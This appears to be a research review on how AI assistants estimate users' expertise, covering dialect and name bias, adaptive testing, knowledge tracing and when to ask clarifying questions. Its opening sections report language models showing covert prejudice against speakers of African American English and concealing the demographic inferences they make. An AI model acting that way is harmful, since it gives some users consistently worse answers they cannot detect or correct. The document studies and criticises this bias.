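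Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve model versions, all now old, the latest being GPT-4. The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any that American surveys had recorded about African Americans since 1933. They also rated its speakers as having lower IQs and matched them to less prestigious jobs. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback improved the open answers but did not change the covert associations. The researchers suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know to look for it, whereas few people recognise the covert kind.

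Two retests in 2026 found the same pattern in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate the translated tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. Tweets in African American English got lower ratings for intelligence, sophistication and articulation. The articulation gap was among the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. An assistant normally reads one message at a time, so the smaller gaps from separate ratings better reflect its situation.

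The other retest gives more reason to doubt the size of the effect. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, asking about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives by 0.18 and 0.12 standard deviations respectively. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and official documents, lowered it. As a baseline, they replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue, which produced differences only modestly smaller than the dialect effects. African American English and Pidgin were also the hardest varieties for the models to predict, so part of the penalty may fall on any text that is rare in their training data, though it would still affect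 users who write that way.

These experiments measured what models predict about a writer, including intelligence and articulateness. None tested whether an answer about medicine becomes simpler when the question is in dialect, but those traits are close enough to skill that a developer has good reason to check.

### Names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI found much smaller effects when they varied users' names in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They had six of the company's models answer 1.1 million real prompts, mostly from ChatGPT users, as if the user had a different name. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to compare the answers and found no statistically significant differences in quality, including accuracy and clarity, by gender or race. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

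A model that recommends a career in nursing or medicine at random will sometimes suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John, and equally often the reverse. To measure harmful stereotypes, the researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random chats for every model, but it exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories.

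The study is less informative about difficulty. Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for smaller differences between groups, such as simpler language in one group's answers. But its judgement of which of two answers was simpler matched the average human judgement only 58% of the time. They also acknowledge that the method can't detect bias triggered by dialect or topic, because changing a name leaves the rest of the message the same.

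### The argument from group averages

Some people would accept that models infer identity and ask why they shouldn't use it. Eloundou and colleagues mention this view briefly as a case for maximising the expected benefit to the user. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Average skill in some subjects differs between groups.
2. A person's name, dialect or interests give some information about their group.
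3. These cues therefore give some information about the person's skill.
4. A more accurate estimate of skill leads to better-matched answers on average.
5. An assistant should give each user the answer most likely to serve them, using all the evidence it has.

The case for letting a user's name or dialect affect an assistant's estimate of their skill has two weaknesses. Some groups do know less about some subjects on average, but the people who ask a question may differ from the group as a whole. A group that does worse on a general health quiz may include many people who have managed high blood pressure for years, and they are the ones asking about lisinopril. Names are also an unreliable guide to a person's background.

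Premise 3 is harder to deny. Fuentes and Mueller call an attribute irrelevant to competence if it shouldn't change a rational assessor's estimate once profession and education are known. A defender of group averages can accept that definition and point out that an assistant usually doesn't know the user's profession or education. The argument therefore depends on whether the attribute adds useful information and whether it is fair to use it.

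Suppose one group has a larger share of novices than the general population, and the assistant knows for certain that a user belongs to it. The table uses invented numbers and applies Bayes' rule to the same cues as before, the word "eGFR" and the follow-up question "What's an NSAID?". Each cell gives the probabilities of novice, intermediate and expert.

| Evidence | Any user | Member of the group |
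|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 |
| "eGFR" | 0.20, 0.54, 0.26 | 0.27, 0.51, 0.22 |
| "eGFR", then "What's an NSAID?" | 0.68, 0.31, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.24, 0.01 |

Knowing the group changes the probability that the user is a novice by seven or eight percentage points, while one technical word changes it by about 45. The most likely level is the same in both columns of every row, so an assistant that writes for the most likely level gives the same answer with or without the group. Knowing the group would change the answer only when the estimate is close to the boundary between two answers. In practice an assistant doesn't know the group for certain, which makes the gain even smaller. Premise 4 may be true, but the improvement is tiny.

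Premise 5 doesn't account for who bears the errors. Imagine two assistants that each underestimate experts 10% of the time. One does so at random, so an expert who asks it twenty questions gets about two answers that are too simple. The other always underestimates the tenth of experts whose dialect it associates with novices, so all twenty of their answers are too simple, and the other experts are never underestimated. The two assistants have the same average accuracy, but the second gives some people consistently worse service, and Wittwer and colleagues' experiment suggests that those people would learn less from it.

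Ordinary cues can also produce repeated errors, but those are easier for the user to correct. A pharmacist who always writes tersely will often look like a novice, but she can fix that by adding one detail. A user whose dialect causes the error would have to change how they write, and would first have to discover that the dialect was the cause. The models in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment almost never named the group they had inferred, even when users asked.

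Chatbots with memory can also carry a guess from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) discussed subjects such as abortion and gun control with ChatGPT until it saved the views of an invented user. In later chats on other subjects, its answers tended to match the politics those views implied. Users can at least read and delete a saved memory, but they can't inspect a model's internal state.

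Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that assistants should tell users about the demographic inferences they make and let users control how those inferences are used. That would meet part of the objection, but few people would accept "I kept this simple because of your dialect" as an explanation. Hardly anyone would be offended by "I kept this simple because you asked what an NSAID is", and the user could correct it in a sentence.

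### Schooling, second languages and children

Some personal facts bear on how an assistant should write even though they are weak evidence of domain skill.

Fuentes and Mueller treat education as relevant to competence, which is reasonable for career questions. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacy degree is strong evidence, but general schooling is very weak evidence, as the kidney patient who left school at fifteen shows. Someone who writes "I never finished school, so keep it simple" is making a request about wording, though, and the assistant should follow it without leaving out any facts. Earlier research that Eloundou and colleagues cite found GPT-4 less accurate for users with less education.

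Signs that English is a user's second language are evidence about how easily the user reads it, so they justify simpler sentences, or an offer to answer in another language, but not simpler terms. A cardiologist who trained in Portuguese may well find the technical terms the easiest words in the answer, since many are nearly the same in both languages.

Fuentes and Mueller count age as the only directly relevant demographic fact, and only for telling children from adults, since a child is almost never an expert in a profession. But children are hard to recognise. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, where users gave no age and mentioned nothing typical of any age group, the probes for Llama and Gemma still drifted towards "child". Casual spelling is therefore poor evidence that a user is a child, but a statement such as "I'm 11" or "it's for my Year 6 project" should lower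 the difficulty of the answer.

With medicine, a child's age also affects what the answer should say. Children need different doses, and a child asking about a blood pressure pill may be about to take someone else's. If a message gives real reason to think the writer is a child, the assistant should ask who the medicine is for and tell the child to check with an adult before taking anything. Because a wrong guess means only that an adult gets one unnecessary question, the assistant can reasonably act on weaker evidence of age for safety than for setting the difficulty of an answer.

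### Which cues to admit

A workable rule is for the assistant to use a cue to estimate a user's skill in a subject only if the cue shows or states what the user knows about that subject, and only if the cue would count equally whoever had written it. This rules out cues linked to skill only through the user's apparent demographic group, even if the group average is accurate.

| Cue | Count towards skill? | Other legitimate use |
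|---|---|---|
| Correct use of "eGFR" | Yes | May also be a medical fact |
| "I'm a nurse" | Yes, less if the field is distant | None needed |
| General schooling | Very little | Follow any request about wording |
| Spelling and punctuation | No | None |
| Dialect | No | Understanding what the message means |
| Signs of a second language | No | Simpler sentences, same terms |
| Name, sex, race or income | No | Addressing the user by name; cost, if the user raises it |
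| Stated young age | Yes | Safety and dose |
| Unrelated hobbies | No | None |

The rule may make estimates slightly less accurate, since spelling could have a weak connection with medical knowledge. A system could follow the rule by first listing the admissible cues in a message and then estimating skill from that list alone. However, the model that writes the answer would still see the whole message and could react to its dialect or spelling, so a developer needs to test the answers too.

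### Checking wording A in two dialects

Paired prompts, two prompts that are identical except for one cue, show how much that cue changes the answer. Wording A has almost no marks of dialect, so the test needs a few more words:

- Standard American English: "can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pill lisinopril, my back is always hurting"
- African American English: "can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pill lisinopril, my back be hurtin"

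The "be" in the second version marks something that happens regularly, which is why the first needs "always". Translating it as "my back is hurting" would lose that meaning and spoil the test, because an assistant would have a sound reason to answer the two messages differently. Someone in regular pain may take ibuprofen for longer, which matters for the kidneys. Fluent speakers of the dialect should check each pair, as Nigerian English speakers did for Abdullah and Orji.

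The tester collects many answers to each version, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. For each answer, the tester records the reading level, the number of technical terms it explains and how many of the six required facts about ibuprofen and lisinopril it contains. Suppose that the average reading level is grade 8.1 for the standard version and grade 7.0 for the dialect version. To judge whether this gap of 1.1 grades could be due to chance, the tester compares two separate batches of answers to the standard version. If those batches differ by 0.2, the dialect probably has an effect. If they differ by 0.9, the test needs more answers.

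One question is not enough, and an average over many questions can hide a problem. If the dialect version gets an answer two grades easier on one question and two grades harder on another, the average difference is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore report both the average difference and the average absolute difference, which is two grades in this example. The average absolute difference is above zero even for a fair model, because answers vary by chance, so it also needs the comparison between batches.

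The available ways to fix a gap found by the check are imperfect. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each dialect tweet the same ratings as its standard translation. This reduced the gap for half the traits when the model was given tweets one at a time, but had inconsistent effects when it was given them in pairs. Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better, but the effect depended on the wording and varied from run to run. A developer could also have a model translate each message into standard English before estimating skill, but translating "be hurtin" as "is hurting" would remove the sign that the user may need ibuprofen for more than a day or two.

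## Estimating skill with a few questions: adaptive testing

Wording A gives an assistant very little fair evidence of the writer's skill. The assistant could learn more by asking, and test designers have spent decades working out how to learn the most about a person from the fewest questions. In a computerized adaptive test, such as the GMAT exam for business schools, a program chooses each question based on the earlier answers. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

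### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Most adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models of how people answer test questions, which testers call items. The models put people and items on the same scale. A person has an ability, θ (the Greek letter theta), and an item has a difficulty, b. An item also has a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it. The chance of a correct answer is

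P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability θ at which a person has an even chance of getting it right (P = 0.5). Testers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, which puts about 95% of people between −2 and 2.

The amount that one answer reveals about θ is the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

This table gives both quantities for an item of difficulty 0.

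| Ability θ | P if a = 1 | Information if a = 1 | P if a = 2 | Information if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

A tester learns most from a question that the person has an even chance of answering correctly, because the result is then hardest to predict. At that point the information is a²/4, where a is the question's discrimination, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. But at an ability of 2, the question with higher discrimination is slightly less informative than the other, since nearly everyone at that level answers it correctly. Asking people what ibuprofen is for may separate some novices from others very well, but it would be useless for telling a pharmacist from a well-informed patient.

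### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a prior for θ. A common choice is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Choose the item with the most information at the current estimate of θ.
3. Update the estimate with Bayes' rule, this time over the whole range of abilities rather than three levels.
4. Stop when the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true ability, is small enough, or when the test reaches its maximum length. Otherwise return to step 2.

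Suppose a person correctly answers a first item of difficulty 0. With a standard normal prior, their most probable ability is the solution of θ = a(1 − P), and the standard error is roughly 1/√(1 + I), where the 1 is the information in the prior. If a = 1, then θ = 0.40 and P = 0.60. The item's information is 0.24, so the standard error falls from 1 to 0.90. If a = 2, the estimate is 0.52 and the standard error is 0.75.

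The test next selects an item with a difficulty near the new estimate, which is about 0.40 after the a = 1 item. If the next item also has a = 1, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. In both cases the standard error is still above 0.8.

A standard error of 0.5 requires a total information of 4, since 1/√4 = 0.5. The prior supplies 1, so the items must supply 3. Items with a = 1 give at most 0.25 each, so the test needs at least 12 of them. Items with a = 2 give at most 1 each, so three could be enough. Real tests need more items, because the user's ability isn't yet known and the items can't match it perfectly.

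One ordinary question can do little to determine a user's level. If 64% of users are novices, 29% intermediates and 7% experts, as in the Copilot figures, the boundaries between the levels fall at 0.36 and 1.48 on this scale. One correct answer to an a = 1 item gives an estimate of 0.40 ± 0.90, which extends from well inside the novice range almost to the expert range.

Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*, tried a shorter adaptive test on the practice version of the Duolingo English Test. People saw a word and had five seconds to decide whether it was real or made up. The old version showed everyone 72 words on fixed cards, and the new one chose 18 words adaptively. Retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores when they take a test twice, was between 0.69 and 0.72 for the 72 words and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the 18. The standard formula for shortening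 a test (Spearman–Brown) predicts only about 0.38 if the old test were cut to 18 words, so the new method recovered much of the reliability lost by shortening. Still, a reliability of 0.55 leaves a standard error of √(1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67 standard deviations.

### Knowledge that changes during the conversation

Item response theory normally treats ability as fixed for the length of a test. A tutor needs an estimate that can change, since students learn between questions. In 1994 Albert Corbett and John Anderson published Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method for tutoring software that tracks each skill separately. The student has either mastered a skill or not, and the program keeps a probability, p, that they have. It also needs the chance of a slip (s), when a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly, and of a lucky guess (g), when one who hasn't answers correctly. After a correct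 answer,

new p = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

With p = 0.3, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66. The program then accounts for the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise. If that chance is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69.

In a chat, copying can have the same effect as guessing. A user may write "NSAID" correctly because the assistant used the word one message earlier. If that raises g to 0.5, the same correct answer gives an estimate of only 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35) ≈ 0.44. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence here. With the original numbers, it lowers the estimate from 0.3 to 0.05, because people who have mastered a skill rarely slip.

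Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, applied the method to conversations instead of exercises. They treated each question from a maths tutor as a test item and the student's reply as the answer. GPT-4o marked the replies right or wrong and labelled each question with the skills it needed. They then trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from the conversation so far whether the next reply would be right, and called the trained model LLMKT.

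AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct reply above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. On 153 real chats between students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, LLMKT had an AUC of 65.8% and Bayesian knowledge tracing 52.5%. On MathDial, a larger set in which human tutors taught students simulated by GPT-3.5, the AUCs were 76.7% and 64.2%. But on the real chats, LLMKT's predictions were right only 58.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% for always predicting the more common outcome. The chats were short, with about four marked replies each, and students moved on to new skills before the model had much of their work to use.

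Two years later, *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) added item response theory to the same kind of model. The model estimates the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next question separately, then combines them with the formula for P. This raised AUC only from 64.9% to 65.3% on a new set of real tutoring dialogues, and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MathDial. In both studies, AUC was about eleven points lower for real students than for simulated ones.

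Separate numbers for ability and difficulty are easier to inspect, but they can still be misleading. In the one conversation that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the student got one of five questions right, while the estimate of the student's ability rose from 0.22 to 0.63. The researchers attribute the rise to the student learning from the tutor's hints. The model may also have learned to generally raise its estimate as a conversation goes on.

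### Language models as examiners

Multiple-choice items would be out of place in a chat, so several teams have had a language model ask the questions. In *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary algorithm picks each item, and a language model rephrases it as a conversational question and scores the free-text reply. If the reply is vague, the model asks a similar question. If the person sounds very sure, it asks for their reasons and discounts their confidence if they give none.

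On average, TestAgent needed 20% fewer questions than ordinary adaptive tests to reach the same error, and 50 volunteers preferred it to a traditional personality test for speed and fluency. Its advantage in predicting people's other answers was small. After five maths questions, it predicted 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 64.9% for the best ordinary method and 64.0% for questions picked at random, and the results varied between runs by more than these differences.

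Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, did without θ altogether. They trained a language model on past students' answers to maths questions, so that it could predict a new student's answer to any question from the answers so far. Before asking anything, the program simulates the possible replies and picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

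gain from question x = H(Z) − average of H(Z | reply to x)

Z is whatever the program is meant to predict, such as the student's answers to five other questions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain. In 10,000 simulated trials, this method predicted the remaining answers better than the alternatives. Choosing questions adaptively helped most when a student's answers were unusual, for example if they could divide but struggled with decimals. A kidney patient who knows the term "eGFR" but not "NSAID" has similarly uneven knowledge, which a single ability score would hide.

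*Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) is the closest work to an assistant's task. Cao and Huang first asked GPT-4o to judge a user's expertise from a single question, and repeated this five times for each question. On one set of academic questions, agreement between the five judgements was 41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This shows that the guesses were unstable, but not that they were wrong, because the questions came from exams and had no real user behind them. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time, and that was arguably the correct answer.

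Cao and Huang's own system, PASSING, questions the user about the topic before answering. It needed 1.2 rounds of questions on average and nearly tripled the accuracy of the expertise estimate. It learned what to ask and how to phrase it by training with programs that simulate users. Some of these programs refused to answer questions that were badly phrased or too demanding, so PASSING also had to learn to avoid such questions.

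The weak point of this approach is that language models are bad at playing people who know less than they do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that models told to act as weak students often still answered correctly. When Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tested a chat-based exam on simulated students, they had to invent a subject, because on a real one the model could draw on what it already knew. Cao and Huang gave their simulators a map of the knowledge each question required and hid parts of it, but a model may still use the knowledge that was hidden. TestAgent's item bank also came from test-takers simulated by GPT-4. Both systems may therefore work less well with real people.

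### What carries over to a chat

An assistant can apply the same principle by asking questions whose answers are hardest to predict. It needs only the user's level, not a precise score, so its questions should target the boundary between two levels, as a pass-or-fail exam concentrates its questions around the pass mark. For the writer of A, that is the boundary between novice and intermediate, because the earlier estimate gave only a 0.03 probability that the writer is an expert.

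Much else about exams does not apply to an assistant. People who sit an exam have agreed to be tested and want to do well. Sharpnack and colleagues note that reliability is lower in practice tests, where people have less reason to try. Someone asking about ibuprofen has even less reason to cooperate and may ignore or resent a question, so the assistant also has to weigh whether asking is worth the interruption. In Scarlatos and colleagues' data, even students who had come for tutoring often answered the tutor's question with one of their own, skipped ahead or asked for a different problem.

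Calibration is a bigger obstacle, because testers normally need hundreds of people's answers to learn an item's difficulty and discrimination, and a question that an assistant makes up on the spot has none. Language models are poor at estimating these values. Li and colleagues asked more than 20 models to judge how hard exam questions were for students, and the correlation with the real difficulty averaged 0.28. On questions from the US medical licensing exam it was 0.13. Models predict discrimination even less well. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on reading questions and found a median correlation of 0.012 among questions written for the same level.

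The more advanced models in Li and colleagues' study also rated questions as easier than students found them, and *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports the same bias in GPT 5.4. This would make an assistant underestimate its users. Suppose it asks a question with a = 1 and estimates the difficulty as 0 when it is really 1.5. An intermediate user with an ability of 0.8 has only a 33% chance of getting it right. If she gets it wrong, the assistant lowers its estimate of her ability to −0.40 and treats her as a novice.

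Asking users to rate themselves would avoid the need for calibration, but a self-rating mixes knowledge with confidence.

### One question for wording A

The best question for the writer of A is one that the assistant has a reason to ask anyway. The table compares four candidates.

| Question | Problem |
|---|---|
| "How much do you know about medicines?" | Asks for a self-rating |
| "Do you know what an NSAID is?" | Does nothing for the user, and hands them a term to copy |
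| "What was your last eGFR?" | Useful medically, but too hard for most novices and many intermediates |
| "Has a blood test ever shown a problem with your kidneys, and do you take anything else, like a water tablet?" | Two questions in one |

The last question is a double question, which exam writers avoid because they can't tell which half a person got wrong. In a chat, the user can answer both halves in one reply, and both affect the advice, since poor kidney function and diuretics each make ibuprofen riskier with lisinopril. A novice can answer the question because it contains no technical terms. The user can't copy the answer from a website, which keeps the equivalent of the guess rate low. Because the question is open, people can answer in as much detail as they like. In item response theory, such an item can have several difficulties, one for each step up in the quality of the reply.

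The estimates for A before any question were 0.72 novice, 0.24 intermediate and 0.03 expert. The chances of each reply below are invented.

| Reply | Novice | Intermediate | Expert | Estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no, just the one pill" | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 |
| "they check my kidneys every year because of the lisinopril, always fine" | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.53, 0.44, 0.03 |
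| "eGFR was 85 in March, no diuretics" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24, 0.48, 0.28 |

About 69% of users would send the plain reply, which only confirms what the assistant already suspected. The other two replies contradict its first guess and leave it less certain than before. On average, uncertainty about the user's skill falls only slightly, from 1.00 bit to 0.87. For comparison, three equally likely levels would give 1.58 bits. The question is useful mainly for the medical facts it gathers, and the answer will still have to mention age and dehydration, which the question leaves out.

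The assistant should give little weight to whether the user can name their other medicines. *Barriers to accessing care for cardiometabolic disorders in Malawi* describes patients who knew what their tablets were for, how many to take and when, but often not what they were called. They identified them by size and colour, partly because clinic staff had not told them the names. Staff interviewed for *A mixed methods evaluation of medication reconciliation in the primary care setting* also found that patients often knew little about their medicines. Testers call an item biased when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. A question about drug names could be biased in this way because it could measure how well a clinic explains things. A reply such as "a small yellow one in the morning" should barely change the estimate of skill, but the assistant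 should ask what the packet says, since the tablet may be a diuretic.

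## Deciding whether to guess, ask or answer at several levels

An assistant that has estimated a user's skill still has to decide how to answer. For wording B, the probabilities were 0.20 for novice, 0.54 for intermediate and 0.26 for expert, so an assistant that always wrote for the most likely level would misjudge nearly half the people who send such a message. It could instead write at one fixed level for everyone, mirror the user's own message, ask a question before answering, let users set the level themselves, or give a layered answer that opens with what everyone needs and puts the detail where readers can skip it.

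### One level for everyone

The simplest policy is to write at the same level for everyone. It needs no estimate of the user's skill and is easy to test, but somebody has to pick the level. Microsoft's Bing Copilot came fairly close to this policy in 2024, writing at a high level. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo rate 25,033 English Copilot conversations from June 2024 on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The model rated each user from the user's messages alone, then rated Copilot's replies twice, once for the expertise they displayed and once for the kind of user they seemed to address.

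GPT-4 Turbo rated 63.9% of users as novices and only 6.8% as proficient or expert, but it rated 77% of Copilot's replies as proficient or expert. Copilot answered above the user's level in 57.4% of conversations and below it in 4.23%. The levels matched in the remaining 38% or so.

A second automatic method scored each user's satisfaction from −100 to 100. Satisfaction was lower when Copilot had underestimated the user, and it tended to be lower when replies showed less than proficient expertise, even for novices. Underestimation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. It was linked to lower satisfaction in complex tasks such as analysis (a correlation of −0.15) but not in simple ones such as recalling a fact (0.02). Users wrote more, however, when replies showed expertise close to their own.

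Satisfaction scores are higher for expert answers whatever the user's level, but this correlation doesn't show that expert answers suit everybody. A thin or wrong reply will look inexpert and also annoy the user. The sample also includes only conversations with at least two exchanges, so it leaves out any novice who gave up after the first reply. When users write more, that may not be a good sign either. In Wittwer and colleagues' experiment, laypeople asked an average of 3.80 follow-up questions when the expert had overestimated them and 2.87 when the expert had underestimated them, against 1.40 when the expert had judged them correctly.

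The labels are also rough. Three of the researchers checked 150 conversations between them, using three levels because they found five too hard to tell apart, and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. Park and colleagues built a similar labeller and compared its labels with people's ratings of themselves. It was off by 1.31 levels on average, compared with 1.60 for random guessing. The 57.4% figure may therefore be too high, because an expert who asks a short, plain question can look like a novice, and Copilot would then seem to have overestimated her.

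### Mirroring the user's message

Models already mirror their users to some extent without instructions. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that they strongly adapt their style to the conversation so far, and that models not trained to follow instructions often adapt more than people do. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, models moved towards their users' word choices more than users moved towards theirs. Both studies measured style, which is closer to register than to difficulty.

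*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, seems to match the difficulty of its answers to that of users' prompts. It used a sample of a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude itself estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompts and the answers. The regional averages of these two estimates had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states (counting Washington DC and excluding Wyoming, where much of the traffic was abusive).

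These near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence of mirroring than they look. Each point is an average for a region, so the correlations can't show whether Claude matched its answers to individual users. Claude also rated both the questions and the answers, and a rater who finds a topic difficult will probably give both high scores.

The mix of tasks could also produce the link without any mirroring. Prompts about developing software needed 13.8 years of schooling, and so did the answers, while for everyday personal tasks the figures were 9.1 and 9.4. If these tasks made up 60% and 40% of conversations in one country, its averages would be 11.9 years for prompts and 12.0 for answers. If they made up 20% and 80% in another, its averages would be 10.0 and 10.3. The country with the higher average for prompts would also have the higher average for answers, even if Claude gave everyone with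 the same task the same answer.

Mirroring uses the difficulty of a message to judge its writer's skill, so it fails when the two differ. A pharmacist who types wording A in a hurry gets an answer written for a beginner, and a patient who copies wording B's numbers from a lab report gets one written for a specialist.

In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a business software product a timed exam on it and let them consult an AI assistant. Novices often copied the exam's wording into their messages, although the researchers had told them not to. Their messages were nearly twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms (an average of 1.97 against 1.22), and a language model that judged expertise from the messages rated the novices highest. In ordinary use of the same product, experts had used more technical terms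 than intermediates. An assistant that matched the language of the exam messages would have given novices the most technical answers.

### Matching a silent estimate

The exam mainly tested what happens when an assistant adapts to a user's level without telling them or offering a choice. To keep estimation errors out of the results, Li and colleagues worked out each person's level from their job and their experience with the product. Thirteen people (five novices, four intermediates and four experts) each answered two sets of eight questions, with ten minutes per set, using an ordinary assistant for one set and a personalised one for the other. The personalised assistant gave novices longer explanations with examples and steps, and experts short, technical ones.

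| Average result | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all participants | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Score, novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Score, intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Score, experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Felt time pressure (lower is better) | 4.85 | 4.69 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 5.00 | 5.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 3.69 | 3.84 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.08 |
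| Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.46 |

The scores cover only the questions on which people used the assistant. Personalization raised scores for novices and experts but lowered them for intermediates. Participants felt less rushed and found the assistant more helpful, but they also found the exam more mentally demanding and the replies harder to understand. Experts rated the personalized replies as better suited to their level than the ordinary ones (3.00 against 2.25 out of 5), while novices rated them as less suited (3.00 against 3.60).

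The researchers attribute much of this to the answers for novices, which were long and slow to arrive. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without time pressure, they preferred the personalised one 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the question they were judging. With so few people, any single difference in the table could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that long explanations help only readers who have time to read them.

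Intermediates also gained little in Park and colleagues' follow-up study. Their satisfaction was 3.66 out of 5 with ordinary answers and 3.67 with answers matched to their self-reported level. Matched answers raised satisfaction from 3.60 to 4.08 for novices and from 3.52 to 4.28 for experts. Ordinary answers probably suit intermediates already, so silently estimating a user's level is useful mainly for novices and experts. Confusing these two groups is also the most harmful mistake.

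### Asking first

A question can replace a guess with something the user has actually told the assistant, but it takes the user's time. Designers of interactive software have long weighed the two. Eric Horvitz's principles for such software recommend asking the user about key uncertainties while taking the cost of asking into account, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a rule for language models. In terms of losses, where a loss is the harm an answer does by not fitting its user, the rule is:

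value of a question = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the reply

The assistant asks a question only if the expected benefit of asking outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it. It estimates this benefit by listing the possible replies, how likely each one is, and how each would change its choice. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings.

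Users can sometimes correct a wrong answer afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this and finds that asking first often gains nothing when corrections are easy. On a household planning task without such corrections, the paper's method met 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained to ask questions met 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in these experiments, which studied uncertainty about what a user wants rather than what a user knows, but the same way of deciding whether to ask applies to skill.

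Clarifying questions can also make people check answers less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or did not. Some of its answers broke a condition that the user had set. The people who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. Someone who has just answered a question about their kidneys may therefore check the advice about kidneys less carefully, even though a mistake there would matter most.

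### Layered answers and user controls

An assistant can give a layered answer without knowing the user's level. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of the mental load of working with AI, recommends a similar approach, which it calls structured disclosure. A chatbot normally has to choose between a full reply, which may overload the reader, and a short one, which may leave out something useful. With structured disclosure, it prepares the full reply but shows only the core, and the user decides whether to open the rest. The optional parts should expand on the point at hand rather than raise new ones.

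For the ibuprofen question, the first layer would give all six required facts in plain words. For wording B, it would also give firmer advice because of the filtration rate of 58. A reader who stopped there would miss no safety information. The second layer could explain how the two drugs affect blood flow through the kidneys and give the terms a prescriber would look up.

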